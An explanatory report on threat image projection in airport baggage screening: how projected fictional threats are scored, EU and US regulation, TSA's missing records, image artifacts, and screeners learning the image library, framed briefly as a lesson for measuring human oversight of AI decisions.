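# Threat image projection in airport baggage screening and its lessons for measuring human oversight of AI decisions

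## What threat image projection is and how airports came to use it

Threat image projection (TIP) is software that inserts pictures of fictional weapons and bombs into the X-ray images that airport security screeners inspect, and records whether the screeners catch each one. Screeners know that TIP is running during their normal shifts but not which bags will appear to hold a threat, so the records reflect how they ordinarily search. Airports have kept these records for more than two decades and use them to train screeners, give them feedback and identify those who miss too many threats.

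People who check the decisions of AI systems can be in much the same position as baggage screeners. Most of what they review is fine, serious errors may be rare, and often nobody counts the errors they miss. Airports have long tried to measure this kind of work.

### One bag, one invented gun

A screener starts a turn at the X-ray machine by logging in with a personal ID. The monitor then shows an image of each bag that goes through. The software leaves most of these images unaltered, but it merges some with a picture from the TIP library, its stock of threat images. It might add a pistol to the image of a suitcase, so that the pistol seems to lie among the shoes and chargers. A picture of a threat object alone that the software projects into the image of a real passenger's bag is called a fictional threat item (FTI).

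The screener has a short, fixed time to report a threat by pressing a button. The US patent *Threat image projection system*, filed in July 1998 and granted in May 2005, gives six seconds as an example. If the screener presses the button in time, the software scores a hit and displays a message on the monitor confirming it. If the time runs out, the software scores a miss and displays a message about the miss. Each showing of a projected threat, with its hit or miss, is one TIP event.

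The suitcase is real, though, and still needs to be properly cleared. A projected pistol can cover a real knife, and a screener who has just found one thing may not have looked at the rest. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analyses records from a European airport where screeners who spotted a projected item had to inspect the same image again without it. American machines also had a routine for misses, in which the conveyor belt stopped and a message directed the screener to search the bag, according to Route Fifty's 2000 news report *Is that a gun or just a security test?*

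A screener may also press the button when the software has projected nothing. The screener then sees a message that no image was projected, so the object on the monitor might be a real gun. Staff at the European airport searched such bags by hand or tested them for traces of explosive.

Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, explain how the software scores these responses for cabin baggage. With the cases that it cannot score added, the outcomes look like this:

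| What the image contains | Screener reports a threat | Screener lets the bag pass |
|---|---|---|
| A projected threat | Hit | Miss |
| No projection, harmless bag | Non-TIP alarm (a false alarm) | Correct decision, absent from the cabin reports |
| No projection, real prohibited item | Non-TIP alarm (a real find) | A real miss, of which no record exists |

A false alarm is a report of a threat in a harmless bag. A non-TIP alarm is any report of a threat when the software has projected nothing, so it can be either a false alarm or the detection of a real weapon. Hofer and Schwaninger point out that the cabin reports therefore yield no valid false alarm rate. The reports they used also left out correct rejections, which are harmless bags that the screener rightly let pass. The method doesn't require this omission, since the patent lists correct rejections among the data to store.

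The bottom-right cell is the one that matters for flight safety, and no software can fill it in. The misses in the top row, which TIP does record, are a substitute. They are a good one only to the extent that screeners respond to a projected pistol as they would to a real one.

### Invented objects and invented bags

Instead of projecting an object into the image of a real bag, the software can show a combined threat image (CTI), a pre-recorded image of a whole bag with a threat in it, between the images of real bags. Airports use CTIs for hold baggage, the luggage that passengers check in. Many of the people who inspect those images sit apart from the passengers and never see the luggage itself, so they can't notice that a CTI has no matching bag.

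CTIs do not work at a cabin checkpoint because the screener sits beside the machine and can see the passengers and what they put on the belt. If the monitor shows a suitcase full of wires while the belt holds two backpacks, the screener knows the image is a test. Hofer and Schwaninger therefore rule out CTIs for cabin baggage.

The American designers seem not to have made this distinction at first. In 1998 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then regulated airport security in the United States, described a system for existing X-ray machines that would project images of threats into real bags and also show images of entire bags. Route Fifty reported the same of the checkpoint machines of 2000, whose software could insert an image of a nonexistent bag among the real ones.

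CTIs have two advantages where airports can use them. Someone can check each finished image beforehand and reject it if it looks wrong or is too easy or too hard. The library can also include invented bags that are known to be harmless. If a screener reports a threat in one of these, the report is definitely a false alarm, so airports can count false alarms, which are hard to distinguish in cabin baggage.

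### Why ordinary screening leaves no record of misses

American screeners could learn little from the job because they so rarely found a gun. According to *Aviation Security* (2000), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, they checked over two million passengers a day and found 1,570 firearms in the whole of 1999. That is about one gun for every 465,000 passengers or, with an estimated 18,000 screeners, one per screener every eleven years or so. Turnover at 19 large airports averaged 126 percent a year, so hardly anyone stayed that long. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, by contrast, 728 screeners went through 1,199,838 TIP events in four years, an average of at least 400 a year each.

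There isn't even a usable count for bombs. The FAA's 1997 figure of 2,764 explosive devices found included pepper spray, fireworks and flares, and the agency later stopped reporting the number because airports had compiled it so inconsistently.

All of these are items that screeners found. A real miss normally leaves no record, because the screener moves on to the next bag believing the last one was clean. Misses were occasionally discovered by accident. GAO noted that every year some passengers passed a checkpoint at one airport and were then found with loaded guns at a second checkpoint on the way to a connecting flight.

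The FAA also checked for misses by having agents pose as passengers and try to carry test objects through. It could fine the airline up to $11,000 when a screener overlooked a standard test object. Screeners missed 13 percent of these objects in 1978 and about 20 percent in 1987. But the patent's inventors observed that screeners come to recognize a tester who keeps returning, and pay more attention when that person reaches the machine. Rotating the testers costs more, and measuring each screener's performance would cost even more.

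The combined results of these tests could also be misleading. In fiscal year 1999, FAA's agents used a smaller share of simulated bombs, which are hard to spot, and a larger share of standard objects, which are easier. Detection rates fell for both kinds of object, but the combined rate rose, and FAA reported that it had almost met its goal for carry-on bags. GAO objected that there had been no progress. TIP uses software instead of agents but still has this problem, because its scores also depend on the mix of threats someone chooses to project.

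TIP was meant to test every screener often, at little extra cost per test, and to give feedback within seconds. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) gives two further reasons for using it: feedback helps motivate screeners, and projected threats make targets less rare, which helps because people detect rare targets less often. The FAA also wanted to use the same TIP results to compare screeners, companies, airports and airlines, to check whether its selection tests and computer-based training worked, and to set the standards by which screening companies would keep or lose their licence to operate.

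### From radar monitors to airport checkpoints

The idea of mixing artificial signals among real ones is older than compulsory passenger screening, which the FAA introduced in 1973. In 1964 the British psychologist Donald Broadbent remarked that people had often suggested it as a way to make radar monitors and industrial inspectors more efficient. The context was research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom appears. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book from the US National Academies, links the importance of that research to surveillance problems of the Second World War that persist in jobs such as industrial quality control and air traffic control.

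Baggage screening fits the description well, but the planted signal has to be a convincing image of a threat inside a bag's X-ray image, produced while the belt is moving. Lyle Malotky, the FAA's chief scientific adviser for civil aviation security, told Route Fifty in 2000 that the concept of threat imaging was about a decade old and that personal computers had only recently become powerful enough to run it.

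Political pressure to improve screening grew after TWA Flight 800 crashed in July 1996. A White House commission called for uniform performance standards for screeners, and in October Congress directed FAA to certify the private companies that employed them. Airlines were responsible for screening at the time, and most hired contractors to do it. The same year, FAA planned a trial of TIP on the CTX 5000, a scanner for checked baggage. It asked for public comment on certification in March 1997 but withdrew the proposal fourteen months later. FAA's *Certification of Screening Companies* (1998) explains that the agency first needed a consistent way to measure screeners and had chosen TIP for this. FAA expected validation of the system to take another six to eight months.

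### What the software had to do

The patent application dates from that summer. Most of the design concerns record-keeping, and the projection itself takes up rather little of it.

Each score must be matched to the right screener, so screeners log in with an ID number and a passcode. The screener's name then appears on the monitor, where a supervisor can check it against the person at the machine. There are four levels of access. Screeners can only run the machine. Checkpoint supervisors can also read the reports, managers at the screening company or airline can add users, and only the FAA's security managers can schedule threats or change the image library.

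The software schedules projections by the number of bags rather than by time, so the rate per bag doesn't rise in slow hours. The FAA manager sets the ratio of projections to bags and how much it may vary at random, then divides the projections among categories. The patent's example gives 30 percent to bombs, 20 percent to guns, 10 percent each to knives and hazardous materials, and 30 percent to combined threat images. Before each projection, the software checks that the object fits the bag, since a large weapon in a small purse would be an obvious fake. If the object doesn't fit, the software cancels the projection. It also displays a notice, because the screener may already have glimpsed part of the object.

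The system records hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections in a database, and supervisors can produce reports from it by month or by screener. The machines of the time could hold only three months of data, so they displayed a reminder to download it after 30 days and an urgent one after 60. After 90 days, the machine stopped scanning bags until someone copied the data.

FAA's management of TIP was looser in practice. *Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999) covered the version that projected images of bags containing bombs on the large explosives detection machines. The auditors found that FAA had given too little instruction on running the program and too little guidance on its settings, and had no controls over who used the restricted passwords.

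### Rollout, and a rule that came too late

The FAA planned to start fitting 284 TIP units to existing X-ray machines at 19 large airports in April 1998. Hardware and software problems ended that plan, and the agency decided to buy new machines with TIP built in. In January 1999, after several delays, it validated the system as an accurate measure of screener performance (GAO, 1999). By March 2000, it was testing 30 of the new machines at six airports.

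The national rollout began that year. Route Fifty reported a rollout of 1,200 systems at 454 airports by the end of 2002, for as much as $80 million, with three approved suppliers: PerkinElmer, Rapiscan and Heimann. GAO instead reported 1,380 further machines and completion at all airports by the end of fiscal year 2003. Each system had to hold at least 350 threat images, and the library already contained nearly 2,400, according to PerkinElmer.

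The FAA could not certify screening companies until the X-ray machines had TIP. Its proposed rule would have required airlines to have TIP on the machines at their checkpoints, and in September 2001 Route Fifty (2001) reported that the final version would take effect within weeks. After the attacks of 11 September, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and made screening a federal responsibility, which removed much of the reason for licensing private companies. More than a year after the attacks, TSA's *Security of Checked Baggage on Flights Within the United States* (2002) still listed the certification rule as a proposal.

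TIP lasted longer than the FAA rule built around it. TSA's *Threat Image Projection*, a web page archived in 2009, describes TIP in daily use at American checkpoints, with a network delivering new threat images to every X-ray monitor. In Britain, the contractor QinetiQ reports in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that it has supported TIP for cabin baggage under the national security programme for more than 20 years. Many other countries now require TIP by regulation, according to Riz à Porta and colleagues, and at many airports a screener whose hit rate falls too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to the monitor.

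Little research has examined whether the scores deserve that much weight. When Buser and colleagues published their analysis in 2025, they knew of only one earlier study of how reliably TIP measures a screener's performance. That study, published by Hofer and Schwaninger in 2005, found poor reliability for cabin baggage.

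## What regulators require and how well the American programme kept its records

How much a TIP score matters to a screener depends on who regulates the airport. European Union rules tie a screener's results to later training and allow them to count when the screener's certificate comes up for renewal. In the United States, TSA policy in 2016 set a secret monthly target and required remedial training for anyone who fell below it. Either approach works only if somebody runs the software, collects the results and reads them, and for several years TSA could not show that this was happening at every airport it oversaw.

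### The European Union's rules

The EU's rules on TIP are in the annex to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (European Commission, 2015), a general regulation on airport security that has applied since February 2016. The consolidated text of 1 January 2023 (European Commission, 2023) covers TIP in two chapters, one on training staff and one on equipment. The current consolidated version dates from 22 March 2026. The amendment that produced it, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (European Commission, 2026), changes other points in both chapters but none on TIP. The Commission also amended the regulation in May 2024 (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1255*; European Commission, 2024) and May 2025 (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920*; European Commission, 2025), so anyone setting up a system should check the figures below against the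 March 2026 version.

The training chapter makes TIP optional. People who operate X-ray machines or explosive detection systems (scanners that raise an alarm when they detect explosives) must keep practising how to recognise threats. Their employer can either give them at least six hours of classroom or computer-based training and testing every six months, or count TIP during normal work as the training if they spend at least a third of their working hours on equipment that has it.

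The equipment chapter describes what a TIP system must be able to do but does not order airports to install one. TIP may still be compulsory, because the Commission puts measures that contain sensitive security information into a separate decision, which it sends to the member states and does not publish. That decision holds the detailed requirements for X-ray machines and further requirements for TIP. Any EU-wide duty to install TIP, fixed projection rate or pass mark could well be there.

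An airport that uses TIP as training needs a much larger library than one that trains people in a classroom. The European Commission requires at least 6,000 images of at least 1,500 threat articles, compared with 1,000 images of 250 articles for the standard classroom library. Both minimums average four images per article, taken from different angles, and both libraries must include the component parts of threats. In 2000, American machines had to hold only 350 images.

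A large library makes it less likely that a screener will recognise a picture from last month instead of finding the threat by searching. For combined threat images (CTIs), the regulation also requires the software and library together to reasonably ensure that no screener sees the same image twice within 12 months. A large library alone does not achieve this. If the software drew each CTI at random from 6,000, a screener who saw 400 a year, roughly the average number of TIP events per screener at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, would get about 13 repeats. To meet the requirement, either the software must track what each screener has already seen or the library must be many times larger.

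The published text sets no timetable for renewing the library. It makes the national aviation security authority responsible for checking regularly that libraries are up to date and that the projections are realistic and relevant. For classroom training, airports may replace the standard library of 1,000 images with the TIP images that screeners miss most often, together with images of recently captured threat articles.

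Many of the remaining requirements are meant to keep the test hidden until it is over. Projected objects must appear in varied positions, spread evenly across the images of bags, so that screeners can't learn where to look. Until the result appears, the monitor must give no sign that a projection is coming or has just happened. An airport may use CTIs only where the screener cannot see the bags going into the machine and cannot work out that an image might be a CTI. The same problem led Hofer and Schwaninger to rule out CTIs for cabin baggage.

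The software must show a message after a hit, a miss or a non-TIP alarm, and after a failed projection that was visible on the monitor. The message must not cover the bag, and it stays up until the screener clears it. After a hit or a miss, the projected image stays on the monitor with the message, so the screener can see what the software added.

The rules on records require each screener to log in with a unique identifier and the system to store individual results for at least 12 months. The American machines of the 1990s had room for only three months of results. A named TIP administrator must be responsible for the configuration, and only authorised people may access the controls. A European airport that follows these rules should avoid the loose control of passwords that the FAA's auditors found in 1999.

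An auditor could confirm that nearly all of these requirements were met without learning whether the scores are any good. The published points on TIP don't set a minimum number of events per screener or a method for turning hits and misses into a score.

### What a low score leads to in Europe

The regulation requires an evaluation of every screener's performance at the end of each six-month period. It doesn't require TIP results for this, although an airport that has them would have little reason to use anything else. The screener receives the result and the employer keeps a record of it. The evaluation must identify weaknesses and guide later training and testing, and it may also count towards recertification.

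Operators of X-ray machines and explosive detection systems are recertified at least every three years. They must pass a standardised image interpretation test and have their performance on the job evaluated. Those who do not complete recertification successfully within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, lose their security entitlements and with them the right to work as screeners. So the published rules attach no automatic penalty to one bad half-year on TIP. A bad half-year leads to training on whatever the screener got wrong, and it may count against them at recertification.

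Some airports go further, by choice or under national rules. Riz à Porta and colleagues, for example, described compulsory retraining and a test. Bassetti (2017) and Di Cato (2021) report that some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

Rewards and penalties make the gaps in the score matter more. A screener can raise their hit rate by searching better or by pressing the button at every doubtful object. The cabin reports lacked a valid false alarm rate, so a manager could tell the two apart only by noticing the extra bag searches and the longer queue. The hit rate also doesn't distinguish better searching from having learned to recognise the library's images.

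### The British version

Britain kept its own version of the EU regulation after leaving the Union. *The Aviation Security (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) delete three chapters from it, including Chapter 12 on security equipment, which in the EU text contains the requirements for TIP systems. They do not delete the training chapter.

A British airport therefore cannot assume that the EU's specifications for TIP, such as storing results for 12 months, still apply. The contractor QinetiQ says British TIP for cabin baggage falls under the national security programme. Any current British standard for the software is probably part of that programme too.

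### A secret target in the United States

TSA was not using TIP when GAO looked at its screening in 2003, but was using it daily by 2009. GAO gave a fuller account of how TSA used TIP scores in September 2016, in a review of how the agency trained and tested its screeners at nearly 440 airports.

Policy at the time required federal security directors, the TSA officials who run screening at airports, to check TIP results every month. Screeners who identified less than a target percentage of the projected threats in a month had to attend remedial training. TSA treats the target as sensitive security information, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding it is.

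If screeners are judged on one month of TIP results, bad luck can push a competent screener below a fixed threshold because there are so few events. Screeners at the European airport averaged about 34 events a month. The six months between European evaluations would give about 200 events.

TSA headquarters also used the results to update the image library over time. It might replace an image that nearly everyone caught with a harder one, or review an image that screeners often missed, in case it was unrealistically difficult. These updates are sensible, but if TSA retires easy images without lowering the target, more screeners will fall below it even though they are as good as before.

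Missing the TIP target had milder consequences than failing TSA's other tests. To keep their jobs, screeners had to pass an annual proficiency review, which included an X-ray image test on a computer away from the checkpoint. Those who failed a component two or, in some cases, three times could be dismissed. TSA also ran covert tests, in which undercover testers tried to carry prohibited items past security. Federal law barred screeners who failed a covert test from screening again until they completed remedial training. The requirement to retrain after missing the TIP target came from TSA policy rather than federal law.

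In 2005, GAO reported that TSA lacked adequate controls to ensure that screeners received the remedial training required by law. TSA policy did not specify who had to make sure that screeners completed their training, and the agency could not document that they had received it. TSA agreed with GAO's recommendations and acted on them, but in 2016 GAO concluded that TSA lacked assurance that screeners with low TIP scores were getting remedial training at all airports.

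### How the results went missing

Airport staff had to download TIP results from each X-ray machine by hand and upload them every month to TSA's central database. TSA headquarters had no process for checking regularly whether every airport had done so.

GAO asked for the data for fiscal years 2009 to 2014 and found missing data in every year. Between 2010 and 2013, some airports in each of TSA's five risk categories reported nothing for a whole year. In fiscal 2013, the worst year, nearly 14 percent of airports sent in no results, which would be about 60 airports. By 2014 all the airports in the top two categories, which are generally the busiest, were reporting again. In the bottom two categories, the share of airports that reported nothing was generally higher in 2013 and 2014 than in earlier years.

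The figure of 14 percent may overstate the share of the workforce missing from the database, because small airports employ fewer screeners. But it counts only airports that sent no results. TSA officials acknowledged that others might have sent partial results, and said it would be hard to work out how much was missing because the number and type of machines at an airport kept changing.

TSA gave several explanations, and they differ in how much they matter for security:

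| What happened | Were screeners being tested? | What TSA lost |
|---|---|---|
| New X-ray machines ran with TIP switched off because of software compatibility problems | No | The tests themselves, with their feedback and scores |
| Older machines could not upload results automatically, and staff did not submit them by hand | Yes | The national copy, though staff could still read the results locally |
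| The airport had no commercial flights for part of the year, or had lost them for good | No, because there was no federal screening | Nothing |
| The airport sent only some of its results | Yes, on at least some machines | An unknown amount |

The first row is the most serious. TSA brought in new screening equipment at certain airports between fiscal 2009 and 2012, and TIP stayed off on those machines for what GAO called an extended period. Screeners using them got no projected threats, feedback or scores, so their directors had no monthly results to monitor. TSA also used TIP to keep screeners attentive and practised in recognising items they rarely see, and that practice stopped on these machines too.

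TSA could not say how many of the gaps came from airports without flights, and it accepted that this did not explain all of them. GAO's report doesn't separate the remaining gaps into those caused by machines that were switched off and those caused by results that nobody uploaded. The distinction matters because screeners go untested on a machine without TIP, while a missing file is only a record-keeping problem.

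Automatic uploading would have dealt with the problem in the table's second row. TSA was working on installing it on all new machines but paused the work after hackers broke into the computers of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency. TSA wanted to review its own cybersecurity before connecting the X-ray machines. The caution is understandable, but it left the agency dependent on manual submission, which it wasn't enforcing.

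GAO judged the data too incomplete to describe national trends and left the scores out of its report. The same data had been used to guide decisions about the image library, so the apparent difficulty of an image reflected only the performance of screeners at airports that reported.

### Nobody looked at the country as a whole

TSA did not systematically look for national trends in the results it did have. Headquarters officials told GAO that they saw TIP mainly as a way for federal security directors to identify which of their screeners needed training and in what.

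Local monitoring doesn't require a national database, since a director can help a screener who keeps missing knives without knowing how screeners in another state are doing. Officials at all ten airports that GAO contacted said that their directors monitored TIP results and used them to decide on training. But ten airports are a small sample, GAO had not chosen them at random, and the officials were describing their own work. If a director somewhere was ignoring the results, headquarters would have had difficulty noticing.

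If one airport's screeners all struggle with the same type of bomb, the director can't tell from local results alone whether they need training or the images are unusually hard. Comparing them with screeners elsewhere would help separate these explanations. It could also show that the whole country has the same weakness, in which case the national training courses would be the place to fix it. TSA had already used another test, the annual proficiency reviews, in this way. It identified which parts of the 2013 reviews gave screeners trouble, including bag searches and pat-downs, and added training on them to the national plan for fiscal 2015.

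TSA had begun to rethink the programme before GAO's report came out. In fiscal 2015 it formed a team to work out a national strategy for TIP. The team's tasks included improving remedial training, deriving performance measures from the data and adding new threats to the library based on intelligence. It was also supposed to develop a formal process for validating and approving library updates, which suggests that TSA did not have a satisfactory one.

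### What TSA changed after 2016

GAO recommended that TSA ensure airports submit complete TIP results, by hand if necessary, and that it analyse the national data for trends that could improve training and testing. The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, agreed with both recommendations. GAO has since closed both as implemented, though their outcomes were quite different.

In October 2016, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued a new directive and a handbook on threat image projection, with new procedures for running it and for collecting and submitting the data. TSA headquarters began sending its regional offices monthly lists of airports whose results were missing. As evidence, TSA gave the Government Accountability Office the lists for October 2016 and examples of emails in which officials in one region followed up with airports. Four airports in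 that region were missing data. TSA obtained it from three, and the fourth had too few passengers at the time to report anything.

This is an improvement, since headquarters could now see which airports had not submitted data and ask them why. But one month of lists and the outcome of the follow-up in one region are rather little evidence for a system of more than 400 airports. GAO closed the recommendation because it was satisfied that TSA had a way to find and chase missing data, without judging whether the scores were accurate.

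It is less clear whether the monthly check and the secret target are still in use. The department told GAO in 2016 that TSA had begun to update its requirements for remedial training after low TIP scores, and the new directive followed within weeks. GAO's account of TSA's later actions runs to July 2017 and does not mention the target or the monthly check. The 2016 policy may therefore no longer be in force.

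TSA later changed its mind about the second recommendation. In its response to GAO's report, the department had promised several analyses by the end of May 2017. TSA would compare the airports with the highest and lowest TIP scores to find out what oversight and remedial training achieved. It would also break down results by type of threat, identify the types that screeners found difficult and develop training for them. A contractor was to design a report linking screeners' results to specific types of image.

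In July 2017 TSA reported that it had analysed several months of data and concluded that TIP results were not ideal for informing training. It argued that because TIP introduces threat images at random, the results do not provide the kind of information that could help design or update training. TSA still considered TIP effective for keeping screeners vigilant at the checkpoint. For training, it would rely instead on intelligence about current threats, results from covert tests and dedicated sessions on interpreting images. GAO nonetheless considered that the analysis met the intent of its recommendation.

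TSA's reason is hard to follow as GAO reports it. Random insertion usually makes categories easier to compare. If the software decides by chance which bags get a knife and which get a bomb, then over thousands of events both will appear in similar bags, at similar hours and in front of similar screeners. A lower hit rate for bombs would then reflect something about the bomb images. That could still be misleading if, for example, the images in the library are unrealistic or out of date, which would be a better reason for caution. GAO's account gives no figures from the analysis, so there is no way to check whether TSA found such a problem, and it gives none for the claim about vigilance.

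European regulators take nearly the opposite view. The European Commission lets airports build classroom training around the TIP images their screeners miss most often, which makes sense only if those misses are informative.

Covert testing, the alternative that TSA preferred, also produces far fewer observations. TSA's main covert testing programme ran roughly 6,500 tests a year nationwide, according to GAO, which also found the programme's earlier results unreliable. The single European airport that Buser and colleagues studied recorded about 300,000 TIP events a year.

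## Making test images that look like real threats

All of those roughly 300,000 events a year came from two image libraries. Buser and colleagues report that the airport had one TIP library of about 1,000 images for X-ray machines that showed each bag from one angle, and another of about the same size for machines that showed two. A screener's hit rate depends on what is in these libraries, and on whether the software can insert a bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag without making it look pasted in.

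### Stocking the library

Bombs made up most of both libraries, with 600 images in one and about 650 in the other. The rest were guns, knives and a small group of other items. If the software was equally likely to pick any image, at least six in ten TIP events showed a bomb. The overall hit rate would then mainly measure how well screeners found bombs, and a screener who was poor at spotting knives could still score well.

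Each object appeared from four angles, so 1,000 images covered only about 250 objects. The angles matter because a threat can be far harder to recognise in one orientation than in another, an effect researchers call view difficulty. A knife lying flat has an obvious outline, but seen end-on it is a small dark mark.

The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images every year. Wang, Megherbi and Breckon (2020), in *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, cite a 2017 aviation circular for Britain's overseas territories that sets almost the same figures as minimum requirements. Bassetti (2017), in *Airport security contradictions*, describes much faster replacement at an Italian airport, where the company responsible for the X-ray equipment replaced the library of 6,000 images every six months.

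Screeners can get to know the objects in the smaller library. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners working in any given half-year saw an average of 345 TIP events. (The four-year total suggests fewer because many of the 728 screeners did not work there for the whole period.) That is about 690 events a year, roughly half from each library. At that rate, a screener would see a particular image about once every three years, but would see a particular object, from one angle or another, more than once a year. If the airport replaced only a tenth of the images each year, most objects would stay in the library long enough for a screener to see them several times.

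The average hit rate at this airport rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the images may have contributed, but experience, training or better staff selection may have too, and their data could not separate these explanations.

### How random placement creates flaws

TIP software chooses a threat image, a bag and a position largely by chance, then blends the threat into the image of the bag. Either step can go wrong. Before their 2022 study, Riz à Porta and colleagues interviewed nine screeners about the flaws they had noticed at work. Poor blending could give a threat the wrong colour, size, sharpness or edges, or surround it with a pale halo. Few screeners had noticed any of these flaws, and none had seen a halo or noticed a sound or delay from the computer that gave a projection away.

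Poor positioning was a more common complaint, which five of the nine screeners raised. It produces two main kinds of artifact, meaning a visible flaw that reveals an image as artificial:

- In a placement artifact, the threat seems to pass through another solid object. One real TIP image showed a bomb running through the heel of a shoe. Overlap alone isn't a flaw, because an ordinary X-ray image flattens everything in the beam's path into one picture, and a gun that overlaps a book may simply be lying on top of it.
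- In an alignment artifact, the threat lies at an odd angle to everything around it. In another real image, a laptop, a watch and a belt all lined up with the tray, while the bomb lay askew. A threat can also seem to float, for example if it tilts away from a laptop that is lying flat.

Four screeners also described images that were technically fine but made no sense as an attack, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where anyone would see it. Riz à Porta and colleagues call these unrealistic scenarios.

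To find out how common the problems were, the researchers collected 600 TIP images from 14 single-view machines at a European airport, half from winter and half from summer, because passengers pack differently in each season. Another 51 screeners rated the images on seven-point scales, with at least 12 rating each image. The researchers counted a flaw as present if its average rating rounded to five or more.

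By this measure, 17 percent of images had a placement artifact and 15 percent had an alignment artifact. Some had both, so 24 percent had at least one artifact. An unrealistic scenario appeared in 26 percent of all images, and 34 percent had an artifact, an unrealistic scenario or both. *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues*, an earlier conference paper by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2018), gives the same figures for placement and alignment, but it reports on the same rating exercise, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

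Screeners at a checkpoint probably notice fewer artifacts than this. The raters had an hour's introduction to the different types of flaw, could take as long as they liked and could display a red frame around the threat. Before they were asked about specific flaws, they said that only 14 percent of images looked artificial in general. But the ratings may also have missed some flaws, because they covered only what screeners could consciously identify. Most screeners have rarely if ever seen a real bomb in an X-ray image, so they may not know if the colour of a bomb in a test image is wrong.

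### Whether the flaws give threats away

An image can look artificial without being easier to catch. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested this by showing the same 600 images to 83 cabin baggage screeners who had not taken part in the ratings.

Each screener inspected 150 images with a projected threat and 450 without one in a simulated screening task lasting 60 to 90 minutes. Screeners had to click on the location of any suspected threat, so they could not succeed just by guessing that a bag contained one. At least 20 screeners saw each image, so the researchers could calculate a miss rate for each of the 600. They fitted a path model, a set of linked equations that estimates how the features of an image affect one another and the miss rate.

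Alignment artifacts made threats easier to find, but placement artifacts had no detectable effect. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest this is because the visual system registers orientation very early, so a tilted object can attract attention before the screener knows what it is. In their account, a screener can't notice that a bomb passes through a heel without first seeing the bomb and the heel as separate objects, and by then has probably found the threat. The experiment didn't test this explanation; doing so would require something like eye tracking.

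Alignment artifacts had a small effect on the airport's overall miss rate. Images with an alignment artifact averaged 2.17 points higher on the seven-point alignment scale than images without one, and each point on the scale lowered the miss rate by about 3 percentage points. Removing the artifact would therefore raise the miss rate for an affected image by about 6.5 percentage points. Only about one image in six was affected, so the overall miss rate would rise by 1.1 percentage points, from 11.7 to 12.8 percent.

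Ordinary features of the image mattered much more than alignment artifacts. The model's effects, standardised to a common scale, were 0.50 for view difficulty and 0.30 for how much other objects covered the threat, compared with 0.16 in the opposite direction for the artifacts. Bags with more clutter and more opaque areas were harder mainly because more of their contents covered the threat.

A bigger problem with the library's realism than artifacts is that the software often projects threats into nearly empty bags or onto trays of loose items such as shoes, keys and jackets, where they are easy to see. When the researchers left out the images with the least complex contents, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. A terrorist would presumably choose a full bag, so the hit rate for all TIP images probably overstates how often screeners would detect a real threat.

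The same images also contain most of the artifacts. According to the earlier ratings, about 7 percent of images with a threat in a bag had an artifact, compared with about 45 percent of images with a threat among loose items. If unrealistic scenarios are included, the figures are 8 and 65 percent. (The 2022 paper says that 42 percent of the images showed bags and 58 percent loose items, but its own totals fit much better if these two figures are the other way round.)

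Airports could therefore fix much of both problems by projecting more threats into fuller bags. Only 6 percent of images with at least medium complexity had artifacts. The software would need to estimate how full a bag is before choosing it, and Riz à Porta and colleagues point to an existing algorithm that does this using the image's fine detail and share of dark pixels. The algorithm would need calibrating for each type of machine. The researchers advise still projecting some threats into sparse trays, because screeners may stop checking those trays carefully if they never see a test in one.

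### What screeners say they recognise

Bassetti's fieldwork is less reassuring. She observed the Italian airport for 13 months from April 2013 and later interviewed 24 of its screeners. They had several ways of spotting a projection that had little to do with deciding whether an object was dangerous. They remembered some images. Others had slightly different brightness around the edges, though only on certain monitors. Sometimes the object, such as a lipstick in a man's briefcase, didn't suit the rest of the bag or its apparent owner.

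Screeners also learned the image library together. They would show projections to nearby colleagues, whether they had caught or missed them. One screener caught an image of three balls and had no idea what it was. A colleague recognised "the three balls" because the image had once fooled him too, and neither seemed interested in finding out what the balls were. Screeners who noticed a projection on a colleague's monitor could also tip them off, and the software would then record a hit for someone who might have missed the threat.

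Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that screeners at their airport were mostly searching for threats. If the screeners had relied only on poor alignment, they would have caught about one threat in six, but the airport recorded a hit rate of 88 percent. This rules out that they relied on poor alignment alone, but they may have searched properly and also used whatever other clues they could find.

The experiment could not have detected most of the clues that Bassetti describes. There were no passengers to compare with the bags. The participants worked at the airport that supplied the images, so they may have already known some of the threats, which would have made the images easier whether or not they had flaws. The model would then show little or no effect of artifacts even if memory helped a great deal. The researchers also had no images of real threats in the same bags for comparison, and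 their estimates depend on the path model's causal assumptions.

Bassetti doesn't measure how often screeners used each clue or how many hits resulted from it. The difference in brightness may also have been specific to the Italian equipment, since no image in the 2022 ratings had an average score indicating a problem with edges or colour. The two studies are compatible if artifacts add little to the hit rate and familiarity adds an unknown amount.

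Remembering an image can also be legitimate learning. The library contains recordings of actual threat objects, and TIP is partly meant to teach screeners what these look like. A screener who remembers the three balls might well stop a bag that contains the real threat. But that memory is of little use against a bomb that looks different from anything in the library, and a hit rate on familiar images doesn't measure how well the screener would detect such a bomb.

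### Choosing what to add and remove

An update to the Italian airport's image library in September 2013 went badly. Earlier libraries had consisted mostly of dangerous items such as guns and bomb parts. The new one also contained many banned but common items, such as nail files and large containers of liquid, and even small containers that passengers could take on board if they presented them separately. Passengers often carry these things, so a screener who saw a bottle could no longer tell whether it was a projection or belonged to the passenger.

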